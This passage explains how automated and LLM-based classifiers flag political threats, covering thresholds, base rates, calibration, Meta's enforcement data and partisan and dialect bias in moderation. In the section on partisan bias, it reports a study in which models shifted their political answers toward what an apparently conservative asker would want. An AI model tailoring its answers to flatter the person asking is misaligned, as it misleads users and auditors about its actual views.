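A joke's location is therefore often more informative than its wording. The clerk may never see a joke posted inside the group, where it mainly affects the other members. The same words can frighten her when strangers send them to her directly, whatever each sender intended. The Secret Service's final rule on "8647", which required some added threat or incitement, would cover a member who posted the phrase with her street address but not the other thirty-nine. That is sensible for an agency that protects people from attack, but a platform that used the same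 rule would leave its ban on harassment largely unenforced.

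## Rare events, thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a classifier gives a threat score of 0.62 to the reply in which a stranger offers to come by the county clerk's house. The platform's software flags posts that score at or above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a moderator sees the reply, but if it is 0.7, the reply stays up unreviewed. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more threats.

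Systems that produce no scores also have thresholds. For a list of violent words, the threshold is the length of the list. In *Violent political rhetoric on Twitter*, Kim (2022) searched for violent tweets about US politics using keywords drawn from about two million online comments that people had labelled as threatening or not. Kim tried lists of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and word pairs and chose 200, judging that any more would probably add only false positives. That judgement seems sensible, but a longer list would have let different tweets into the study.

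### Precision when threats are rare

To work out how many flags will be right, a platform needs the classifier's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate, which is how common threats are among all the posts it examines:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all posts that are threats and are flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies to election officials, recall was 0.75, the false positive rate about 0.018 and the base rate 0.008, which gives the same precision of 0.25 as before. If only 8 of the replies had been threats instead of 80, precision would have been about 0.03, so about 97 of every 100 flags would have been wrong even though the classifier was just as good at telling threats from harmless replies.

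### ISD's count of violent posts about US officials

A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, gives an example of these numbers from a real system. For *Tick tock traitor*, Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak (2026) searched X, Reddit, Bluesky, YouTube and thousands of web forums for posts from October 2021 to September 2025 that contained violent keywords near the names of 26 prominent officials, 13 from each party. All 26 had previously received credible threats.

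The search returned about 16 million posts. Collecting them all would have taken more than 200 days because of limits on data access, so ISD took a random 5%, or 800,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discarded posts that had nothing to do with violent rhetoric, and the larger GPT-4o applied stricter criteria to the rest, leaving about 12,500. Another GPT-4o classifier then identified whom each post threatened, which was necessary because people often mention one official while threatening another. Of the violent posts that mentioned one public figure's X account, 85% targeted someone else. About 8,500 posts targeted the 26 officials, and multiplying by 20 to account for the sampling gives ISD's estimate of at least 170,000.

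ISD's category of "violent rhetoric" includes explicit and veiled threats, but also dehumanising language and wishes for death, such as telling Joe Biden "I hope you die". Doctor and colleagues excluded insults, calls to imprison officials, ambiguous phrases such as "get rid of" and "likely sarcastic or satirical references to violence". These exclusions avoid many of the false alarms described in earlier sections, but they rely on GPT-4o to identify sarcasm, and the study doesn't report how many posts it excluded for that reason. GPT-4's errors in the Reddit test suggest that some of those posts were real threats. The reply to the clerk would never have reached the model, because it contains no violent keyword.

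Violent posts rose by 241% between the first and last twelve months of the study. Posts about unrelated subjects such as pizza and puppies rose by only 6%, so growth of the platforms doesn't explain the increase. But all posts with an official's name near a violent keyword rose by 179%, so the violent share of those posts grew by only about 22% (3.41 ÷ 2.79). Most of the rise therefore accompanied a general increase in posts that mention officials and violence together, which would include news and arguments about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. The officials still faced more than three times as many violent posts.

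Of the violent posts, 56% targeted Republicans, 42% targeted Democrats and 2% targeted both. Trump alone accounted for 47%, which leaves about 9% for the other twelve Republicans. Posts against Republicans rose by 364% and those against Democrats by 124%, and the gap opened after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that these totals largely reflect Trump and may not apply to less prominent officials, a group that would include county clerks.

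Bluesky and Reddit had more violent posts against right-wing officials, while X had a disproportionate share of those against left-wing officials. X supplied 68% of all the violent posts, but also 68% of the posts about pizza, puppies and football, so the first figure is weak evidence of whether its users are unusually violent. Most of the people who posted violent content seemed to be ordinary partisans, with phrases such as "lifelong democrat" or "Trump 2024" in their profiles and few references to extremist groups.

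### Ten violent posts

Doctor and colleagues checked their classifier against 700 posts that they had labelled by hand. They report an F1 of 0.80 and four errors, two false positives and two false negatives. Those figures reveal how many violent posts the check contained, because F1 has another form:

F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false positives + false negatives)

With two false positives and two false negatives, an F1 of 0.80 means there were eight correct detections, so only ten of the 700 posts were violent. Precision and recall were both 0.8, and the classifier wrongly flagged two of the other 690 posts, a false positive rate of about 0.3%.

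Eight correct flags out of ten is weak evidence about precision. A classifier with 50% precision would do at least that well in about one check in eighteen. A 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from 0.49 to 0.94, so between about 6,100 and 11,800 of the 12,500 flagged posts may have been violent. This assumes that the 700 posts were a random sample of the 800,000. They may well have been, since the classifier flagged 1.4% of the 700 and 1.6% of the whole set.

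The uncertainty affects ISD's totals less than individual labels. If a classifier misses as many violent posts as it wrongly flags harmless ones, the errors cancel out in the count, and if the error rate is steady, the trend will still be roughly right. But the rate may change, because people probably joke about violence differently in the week after an assassination attempt, when ISD recorded some of its sharpest spikes. The errors also don't cancel out for someone who wants to act on individual posts, since missing one person's threat doesn't make up for wrongly flagging someone else.

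Doctor and colleagues could have done a better check with little more work. If they had read 400 flagged posts and found 80% of them violent, the interval would have run from about 0.76 to 0.84. To estimate recall, they would have needed a separate sample of unflagged posts. They did test the classifier that identified the targets on 500 violent posts, where it reached an F1 of 0.81. This figure is firmer, but some of the 8,500 posts will be misclassified at one step or the other.

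### One threat in 100,000 posts

A security team may be looking for something much rarer than violent rhetoric, such as messages from people who have started to make plans. The table applies the recall (0.8) and false positive rate (0.29%) from ISD's check to a million posts.

| How common threats are | Threats in a million posts | Threats flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
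|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 70 (as in ISD's check) | 14,300 | 11,400 | 2,900 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 2,900 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 2,900 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 2,900 | 0.3% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the posts in each row are harmless. In the last row, a moderator who spent a minute on each flag would read for about six hours to find one threat.

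This calculation assumes that the error rates would stay the same for a different kind of threat and a different pool of posts, which is doubtful. Every harmless post in ISD's pool had a violent word near a politician's name. The classifier would presumably make fewer false alarms on posts about gardening or the weather. It might also find less than 80% of the threats if the people who wrote them had hidden what they meant. The false positive rate is based on two errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.08% to 1.05%. Over that range, the share of correct flags in the last row falls from about 1% to less than 0.1%. For half the flags in that row to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 125,000.

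A second classifier run on the flagged posts is unlikely to make its mistakes independently of the first, since a deadpan joke that one language model misclassifies will often be misclassified by another. If its mistakes were independent and its error rates were the same, it would keep about six of the eight threats and only about eight of the 2,900 harmless posts, which would raise precision to over 40%. A person who can open the thread and look up the sender has evidence that the first classifier lacked.

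### What police and prosecutors receive

Reports from people who feel threatened contain a much higher share of real threats than a social media feed does. In its first year, the Election Threats Task Force, which the US Justice Department set up in 2021, reviewed more than 1,000 messages and calls that election workers had reported as hostile or harassing. About 11% met the threshold for a federal criminal investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Election Threats Task Force Briefing with Election Officials and Workers*. The rest were often abusive but contained no threat of unlawful violence. Because some people sent several messages, the number of separate investigations was less than 5% of the number of reports. By then, the task force had charged four federal cases and joined a fifth.

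Good Morning America later reported similar totals of more than 2,000 referrals, 100 investigations, 20 people charged and 15 convictions. It attributed the modest numbers partly to the First Amendment, which protects many of the messages. Election officials also criticised the task force for bringing too few cases, so the number of charges is a poor estimate of the number of threats.

A classifier's false positive rate depends on the harmless posts it is tested on, so a developer can't assume it will hold in another setting. Potential crimes make up 11% of these reports. At that base rate, ISD's error rates would make 97% of the classifier's flags correct. That figure is far too optimistic, because nearly all the lawful messages here are hostile, whereas the harmless posts in ISD's pool included many that merely mentioned violence. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in five of the lawful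 messages, its precision would be about 33%.

The US Capitol Police investigated 14,938 "concerning statements, behaviors, and communications" against members of Congress, their families, their staff and the Capitol complex in 2025 (U.S. Capitol Police, *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025*, 2026). That is 58% more than the 9,474 cases in 2024 and nearly four times the 3,939 in 2017 (U.S. Capitol Police, *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024*, 2025). The police say their outreach has brought in more reports, which may explain part of the latest rise. The Secret Service had handled 10,000 threat-related cases in 2026 by July (ABC News, *Off the charts*, 2026).

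These are counts of cases, many of which involve concerning behaviour without a threat. They don't give a base rate, because nobody has counted all the messages sent to or about the same officials. To estimate what share of its posts are threats, a platform has to label a random sample. If threats are as rare as one in 100,000 posts, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none.

### Calibration

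Scores are calibrated if they match how often the predicted event occurs. Of all the posts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% should be threats. Developers check this by grouping posts with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that annotators labelled as threats. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. In the example of 10,000 replies, a program that gave every reply a score of 0.008 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish threats from other replies.

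A classifier calibrated on one collection of posts can be badly wrong on another, because many test sets contain far more threats than a real feed. The correction uses odds, the probability that a post is a threat divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds in the feed = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in the feed ÷ base-rate odds in the test set)

Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a set in which half the posts are threats, and it gives a post a score of 0.9. In that set, a post with this score has a 90% chance of being a threat, or odds of 9 to 1. In a feed where one post in 1,000 is a threat, the odds for the same score fall to about 0.009 to 1, a probability of about 0.9%. This adjustment is exact only if threats have the same characteristics in the feed as in the original set, and harmless posts do too.

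A developer can also prompt a language model to estimate the probability that a post is a threat. The model generates that figure as text, just as it generates the label, and nothing guarantees that posts rated at 95% are threats 95% of the time. The ISD and ThreatCore results concern only labels, so they don't show whether a model's stated confidence about threats is reliable.

The closest evidence in the studies described so far comes from the dog-whistle research, in which Kruk and colleagues treated GPT-4's consistency as a sign of confidence. Precision was about 11 percentage points lower in the collection they built this way than in their first small test. The two sets contained different examples, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure overconfidence, but it shows that a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong more often than a first test suggests.

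Different systems also disagree. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective API, in a study described by the Annenberg School for Communication. Some systems flagged hate speech that others classified as acceptable. Their makers may have set different standards, so the disagreement doesn't show which scores are miscalibrated. But a platform that replaces one model with another can't assume that its old threshold of 0.7 will work the same way.

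Even perfectly calibrated scores would be calibrated only to the annotators' labels. A score of 0.67 for the reply to the clerk would mean annotators had labelled about two-thirds of similarly scored posts as threats, not that there was a 67% chance the stranger was serious.

### What each mistake costs

With calibrated scores, a platform can derive its threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let F be the cost of flagging a harmless post and M the cost of missing a threat. If a post has probability p of being a threat, flagging it is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or in other words when

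p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a flag only sends a post to a moderator, and the platform considers leaving a threat unread 49 times as bad as wasting a minute of a moderator's time. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02. If a flag instead deletes the post without anyone reading it, and the platform considers a wrongful deletion four times as bad as leaving a threat up, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the clerk's reply really had a 62% chance of being a threat, it would go to a moderator but stay up in the meantime.

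Low precision is therefore sometimes acceptable. Reviewing a queue of mostly false alarms may be a good use of a moderator's time if the threats in it are serious enough, but the same flags would be indefensible as grounds for automatic suspensions or police visits. How much weight to give missed threats and false alarms is a matter of judgement, and the people harmed by these errors usually don't make that decision.

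### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a change in how it balances missed violations against wrongful removals. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that automated filters had been taking down too much legitimate content. Meta would now use them to look for illegal material and severe violations, and would act on lesser violations only after someone reported a post. It would also tune the filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said that Meta would catch less bad content.

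Meta said in its first report after the change that it had halved its mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the US at more than 75% by that quarter. Automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. That drop alone would have roughly halved the mistakes if precision had stayed the same. The larger reduction in the US suggests that precision also improved, though the two sets of figures may not cover the same content.

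The number of missed threats is harder to establish. The Ynet article describes a June 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, which used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1 to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress. CCDH found that violent threats had quadrupled. But the sample had also grown, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, partly because Meta had begun to recommend more political content at about the same time. Threats per comment therefore rose to about 1.6 times the earlier rate.

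| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | more than 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats per comment rose by about two-thirds, while harassment per comment didn't rise. Members of Congress still received four times as many threats, as CCDH reported, but much of that increase came from the greater number of comments. The rest could come from weaker filters, angrier politics or both. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) lists violence and incitement among the areas where Meta scaled back its automated enforcement, which makes weaker filters a plausible cause.

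CCDH's classification was about 79% accurate, according to Ynet. That figure probably describes a sample with a high share of abuse. It can hardly apply to all the comments, because that would mean more than 1.5 million errors in a study that flagged only about 100,000 comments as abusive. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, but hateful conduct falls under a different rule from threats.

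Meta has since published its own estimates of precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff relabel a sample of the posts the company has acted against. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for that quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. The company also says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. People produce hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, so a rate of 0.1% would mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

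These averages cover many rules, including those on nudity and drug sales, and precision is probably lower for threats. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* acknowledges that people often threaten violence "in non-serious ways", so a moderator has to judge seriousness as well as wording. Posts that only just pass a threshold are also more likely to be harmless than those far above it, a difference that an average does not show. Meta samples only posts it has acted against, so the averages contain no information about the threats it missed.

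Meta is moving more of its enforcement to large language models. In December 2025 it announced that the shift would take place over the next few years and that human reviewers would still handle the most sensitive and difficult decisions. During the autumn 2026 election season, Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms. The company blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). A system with an average precision above 90% can still make such errors, and the average doesn't show whether they fall evenly across political groups.

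Meta has also begun to use AI to estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the models it uses for these estimates are similar to the ones it uses to remove posts, both will often miss the same veiled threats, and the published figures will make the platforms look safer than they are.

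## Which political communities are wrongly flagged

American conservatives have long complained that social media platforms are biased against them. Black, left-wing and pro-Palestinian users say that automated moderation silences them. People on both sides tend to cite the number of posts or accounts a platform has removed, but that number depends partly on how often each group breaks the rules. An auditor who wants to know whether a system wrongly flags one community more than another needs to compare their false positive rates, meaning the share of each community's harmless posts that the system flags.

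Suppose two communities, A and B, support rival candidates, and each community posts 20,000 replies to election officials. A classifier flags 80% of the threats and 1% of the harmless replies in both, but threats make up 2% of A's replies and only 0.5% of B's.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 400 | 100 |
| Threats flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 196 | 199 |
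| All flags | 516 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 29% |

A harmless reply has the same 1% chance of being flagged in community A as in community B, yet members of both communities can make an accurate complaint. The platform flags members of A almost twice as often as members of B, while 71% of the flags against B are wrong, compared with 38% of those against A.

A community here means the people who write the posts. Many studies sort posts by their target or topic instead, which is easier but doesn't show whose posts are wrongly flagged. Someone who threatens a Republican senator is probably a Democrat, but may be a Republican who feels betrayed.

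### Why the measures can't all be equal

The platform might try to make its flags equally reliable for both communities. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that shows what this would cost:

false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × recall

Community B's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.25% for 62% of the flags on its replies to be correct, with recall still at 80%. A harmless reply from community A would then be four times as likely to be flagged as one from community B.

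Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data had reoffended.

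*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem about scores. Applied to threats, its three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each community, that harmless posts get the same average score in both communities, and that threats do too. All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or threats are equally common in both communities, and they can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. The theorem also applies to human moderators.

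A platform therefore has to choose which measure to equalise. For political speech, the false positive rate seems the better choice, because an innocent person's chance of being flagged then doesn't depend on how their political allies behave. The drawback is that moderators will find more mistakes among the flags on the more peaceful community, as in the table, so they should check those flags at least as carefully as the other community's.

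The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows which posts are harmless. If annotators label one side's jokes as threats, flags on those jokes will count as correct, and the auditor may find no difference between the communities. The labels will also make that side look more threatening than it is.

### Annotators, keywords and slogans

Annotators' politics affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Conservatives tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44), but they rated posts with swearing or in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, as more toxic. A conservative annotator might therefore excuse a fellow conservative's racist post but object to a profane one.

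In a second study, closer to how researchers usually build datasets, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning no longer significantly predicted the ratings of those posts. The effect of political leaning may therefore be weaker in an ordinary dataset than the first study suggests.

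A keyword list can be one-sided even if every annotator is fair. The Secret Service's short-lived order on "8647" concerned a slogan used against Donald Trump. A platform that added "8647" to its list of threats, but not "8646", would flag Trump's opponents and ignore people who made the same joke about Joe Biden.

The choice of targets also affects who is wrongly flagged. A system that looks only for threats against the sitting president will mostly examine posts by the president's opponents. They will get most of the wrongful flags even if the system makes mistakes equally often on all the posts it examines, and the affected side will change when the other party wins the presidency. ISD reduced this problem in its study of violent rhetoric by choosing equal numbers of officials from each party.

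Slogans have a similar effect. Models that treat "lock her up" as a threat will wrongly flag whichever side is demanding prison for its opponents at the time. A label that covers support for deportation will mostly affect the right, and a detector that takes every guillotine joke literally will probably affect the left more.

### Dialect and reclaimed insults

The clearest evidence of unequal false positive rates concerns dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets and used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white users. For the second classifier, which labelled tweets as abusive,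 the corresponding error rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

An audit of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The first classifier was correct on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others. Most tweets in that collection were labeled "offensive", so a classifier could score well on the dialect by applying that label almost automatically.

Some errors come from words whose meanings differ between communities. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless. Members of a group can also use a reclaimed insult such as "queer" in a friendly way when outsiders often can't, but the input to a text-only classifier doesn't include who is speaking.

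The problem appeared in more than one dataset. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. The classifiers generally labelled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. Unlike Sap and colleagues' error rates, these rates don't separate wrongful flags from correct ones.

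Language models have the same problem, although the gap looks smaller in one recent test. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 models' ratings of matched texts in African American and standard English. Eighteen of the models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic, by 0.09 on average. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven datasets, then trained smaller classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had higher false positive rates on tweets in African American English, so replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't avoid the bias.

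A large majority of Black voters support Democrats, so a classifier that misjudges African American English will wrongly flag more of that party's supporters, even if nobody involved thought about party.

### Partisan bias in language models

Researchers can test a model directly for partisan bias by giving it the same text in different political settings. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 comments from news sites that annotators had judged harmless. They put a short introduction before each comment, saying it came from a discussion about Republicans, Democrats or a neutral topic. Three models then rated the comments for toxicity. The table gives the additional wrongful flags per 1,000 comments, compared with the neutral introduction.

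| Model | Discussion about Democrats | Discussion about Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 10.6 |

All three models wrongly flagged more comments when the introduction said the discussion was about Republicans. The design is strong because the comments were identical, but the largest gap between the parties was only about nine comments in 1,000. It's unclear which side this harms, because the introduction didn't give the commenter's party and many comments in a discussion about Republicans come from their critics. All three models are now old, so the gap may have changed.

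Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had models take political sides by giving them short descriptions of invented people, called personas. They used a political questionnaire to find the personas with the most extreme views. The models then classified 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as hateful toward a political group. The table shows the share of these posts that Llama 3.1 70B classified as hateful.

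| Target of the post | With left-wing personas | With right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |

With either type of persona, the model more readily detected hatred directed at that persona's political side. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. With left-wing personas, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more posts regardless of the target.

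Every post in this test was hateful, so it measured recall but not false positives. Civelli and colleagues report results on a separate set of 10,000 posts, some hateful toward groups such as Muslims or women and some harmless. Their precision, recall and flagging rates imply that Llama 3.1 70B wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless posts when given left-libertarian personas and about 20% when given right-authoritarian ones. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.779 and 0.789, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

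These personas were deliberately extreme, and a platform would have no reason to tell its moderation model to think like a partisan. The experiment shows that a prompt can introduce partisan bias, but it doesn't measure how much bias a model has without one. A more realistic risk is that whoever writes a platform's prompt will describe harmful speech mainly through examples from one side.

A model's answers to political questionnaires are weak evidence of how it will treat a threat, because they can depend on who seems to be asking. These answers often lean left, which leads many people to expect bias against conservatives. However, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models shifted their answers substantially to the right when the person asking seemed conservative, but hardly shifted when the person seemed progressive. This suggests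 that their usual left-leaning answers may partly reflect a guess that the person asking is progressive. Testing models directly on posts would give much better evidence.

Models can also guess the author's politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave GPT-4o comments by about 2,000 active members of Reddit's conservative and Democratic forums. The model identified people's side with an F1 of 0.80 using only their comments in non-political forums, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This was possible partly because tastes and cultural references, such as Taylor Swift or Tesla, have become associated with one party. These users were committed partisans, and most people would probably be harder to classify.

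Giving a moderation model an author's past comments helps it detect sarcasm, but those comments also reveal the author's likely party. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a model that infers someone's party then treats their posts differently. A platform could check this by giving a model the same ambiguous reply, first with a conservative's comment history and then with a progressive's.

### Unequal sanctions and unequal conduct

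Conservatives can point to a large difference in how often platforms punish the two sides. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, summarises a *Nature* study in which he and four colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election. Half had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, blamed such disparities on political bias, according to Reason.

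The best version of the conservative complaint is about the rules as well as the people who apply them. Platforms decide which kinds of bad behaviour to punish, and a rule can be worded neutrally but apply mainly to one side. For example, if a platform counts demands for deportation as threatening but accepts equally angry demands to jail a president, conservatives will get more flags even if moderators apply the rule perfectly.

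Mosleh and his colleagues argue that the gap in suspensions isn't evidence of bias, because the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. To meet the objection that fact-checkers lean left, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites, and the difference was about the same. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters.

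Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar pattern in X's Community Notes, where users decide together whether a post is misleading. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, though Republicans weren't noticeably overrepresented on the platform. A decision requires agreement among people with diverse views, so the difference is hard to blame on one side's prejudice.

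These two studies make a strong case that unequal sanctions can reflect unequal conduct. But both concern misinformation, and people who share unreliable news don't necessarily threaten anyone. The *Nature* study also doesn't rule out bias, as its researchers acknowledge. Comparing false positive rates would require knowing how many of the suspended users had broken no rule, and nobody checked this. The study period included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so Twitter probably suspended some of these users for reasons unrelated to misinformation.

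The evidence on hostile language is less one-sided. In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026), 21.4% of right-leaning posts, 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral posts were toxic. The right's toxic posts were more intense on foreign policy, and the left's on the economy, healthcare and guns.

Small differences between individual posts can produce a large difference in flags. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of election posts on X, found that Republican posts were negligibly more toxic than Democratic ones. On each party's posts, replies from the opposing side were more toxic than replies from the party's own supporters. But 269,595 Republican accounts engaged with Democratic posts, while 74,081 Democratic accounts engaged with Republican posts. For that reason alone, a fair classifier would flag far more Republican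 replies, and Democrats would be right that they receive more abuse.

Studies like these can't settle whether the groups behave differently, because they measure toxicity with automated scores. If the scorer's false positive rate were about three percentage points higher on right-leaning posts, that alone would produce the gap between 18.9% and 21.4%. A bias in the other direction could hide a larger gap. Researchers need posts labelled by politically balanced readers to distinguish differences in conduct from bias in the scorer.

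Left-wing and minority users have the better evidence of wrongful flags, because the dialect studies measured false positive rates directly. They also object to the flagging of posts about racism, and Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, cite research in which both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged descriptions of racial discrimination as toxic. Such a system can silence people for reporting abuse they have received.

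These complaints can all be true. Conservatives may break some rules more often while a model also wrongly flags more comments in discussions about them, and Black users may get more wrongful flags than the average for either party. There is therefore no simple way to rank political communities by how badly automated systems treat them.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Most of this research uses American posts and American parties. The *Nature* study also used data from 16 countries, where conservatives shared more claims about COVID-19 that were clearly false. In Britain and Germany, conservative politicians linked to lower-quality news sources than liberal politicians did. These findings extend the argument about unequal conduct beyond the United States, but again only for misinformation.

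*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of the war between Israel and Hamas. Pro-Palestinian comments had higher average toxicity scores than pro-Israel comments, though the difference depended strongly on the topic. A platform that applied one toxicity threshold to all of them would probably flag more of the pro-Palestinian comments. Some may have been more hostile, but people also use violent words to describe civilian deaths, and a toxicity score doesn't separate hostility from descriptions of violence.

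Differences between varieties of English could cause further errors. In Singh and colleagues' test, a model with a plain prompt recognised American sarcasm far more often than Indian sarcasm. If that gap carries over to threats, a model would be more likely to flag an Indian voter than an American voter for joking about storming an election office. No study described here tests this.

### How little of the evidence concerns threats

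None of these studies compares false positive rates on threats between political communities. They measure toxicity, hate speech, offensive language or misinformation, and the results may not carry over to threats. Swearing can reasonably raise a toxicity score, but a good threat classifier should not flag it unless the writer also suggests harm. The dialect gap could therefore be smaller for threats, or larger if the classifier flags friendly slang that contains violent words.

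The study closest to the subject of violence is Myers and Gao's *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025), which gave models ten everyday conflicts and asked them to respond as people of different races, ages and home counties. The models' written answers were mostly peaceful, but the probabilities they assigned to violent answers varied between groups, often in ways that contradicted research on crime. For example, the models rated violence as less likely for 15-year-olds than for older people. Myers and Gao advise violence prevention programmes not to use language models to detect violence yet, although their experiment doesn't measure detection and includes no political personas.

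A direct audit would need many posts because false positives are rare. An auditor would need about 7,700 harmless posts from each community to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. ISD's hand check of its classifier covered only 690 posts, far too few to compare the parties.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

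One remedy is to use politically balanced raters, as the misinformation studies did. The difference between the parties remained when balanced groups judged the news sites and when users with diverse views judged posts on X. Balanced raters make a system's decisions easier to defend, but they won't produce equal numbers of flags if the parties behave differently.

Chen and Lee tested a related remedy, making moderators more representative of the population. They used 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 comments to simulate thousands of 20-person moderation teams. One randomly chosen team member's rating of each comment decided whether it stayed up. They then measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity each group perceived.

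As the share of men on the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A nationally representative team narrowed most gaps compared with teams that resembled actual moderators, but Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users still got the least protection. When a single moderator decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual people had to make up more than about 40% of the team before they were protected as well as other users. When the decision required a majority of five moderators, that threshold rose to about 70%.

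Chen and Lee's simulation measures abuse that moderators miss, not posts they wrongly remove. A team that removes more comments will usually protect people better on this measure, even if many of the extra removals are mistakes. The simulation also didn't vary the moderators' politics, so it doesn't show whether a team split equally between Republicans and Democrats would treat the two sides more evenly.

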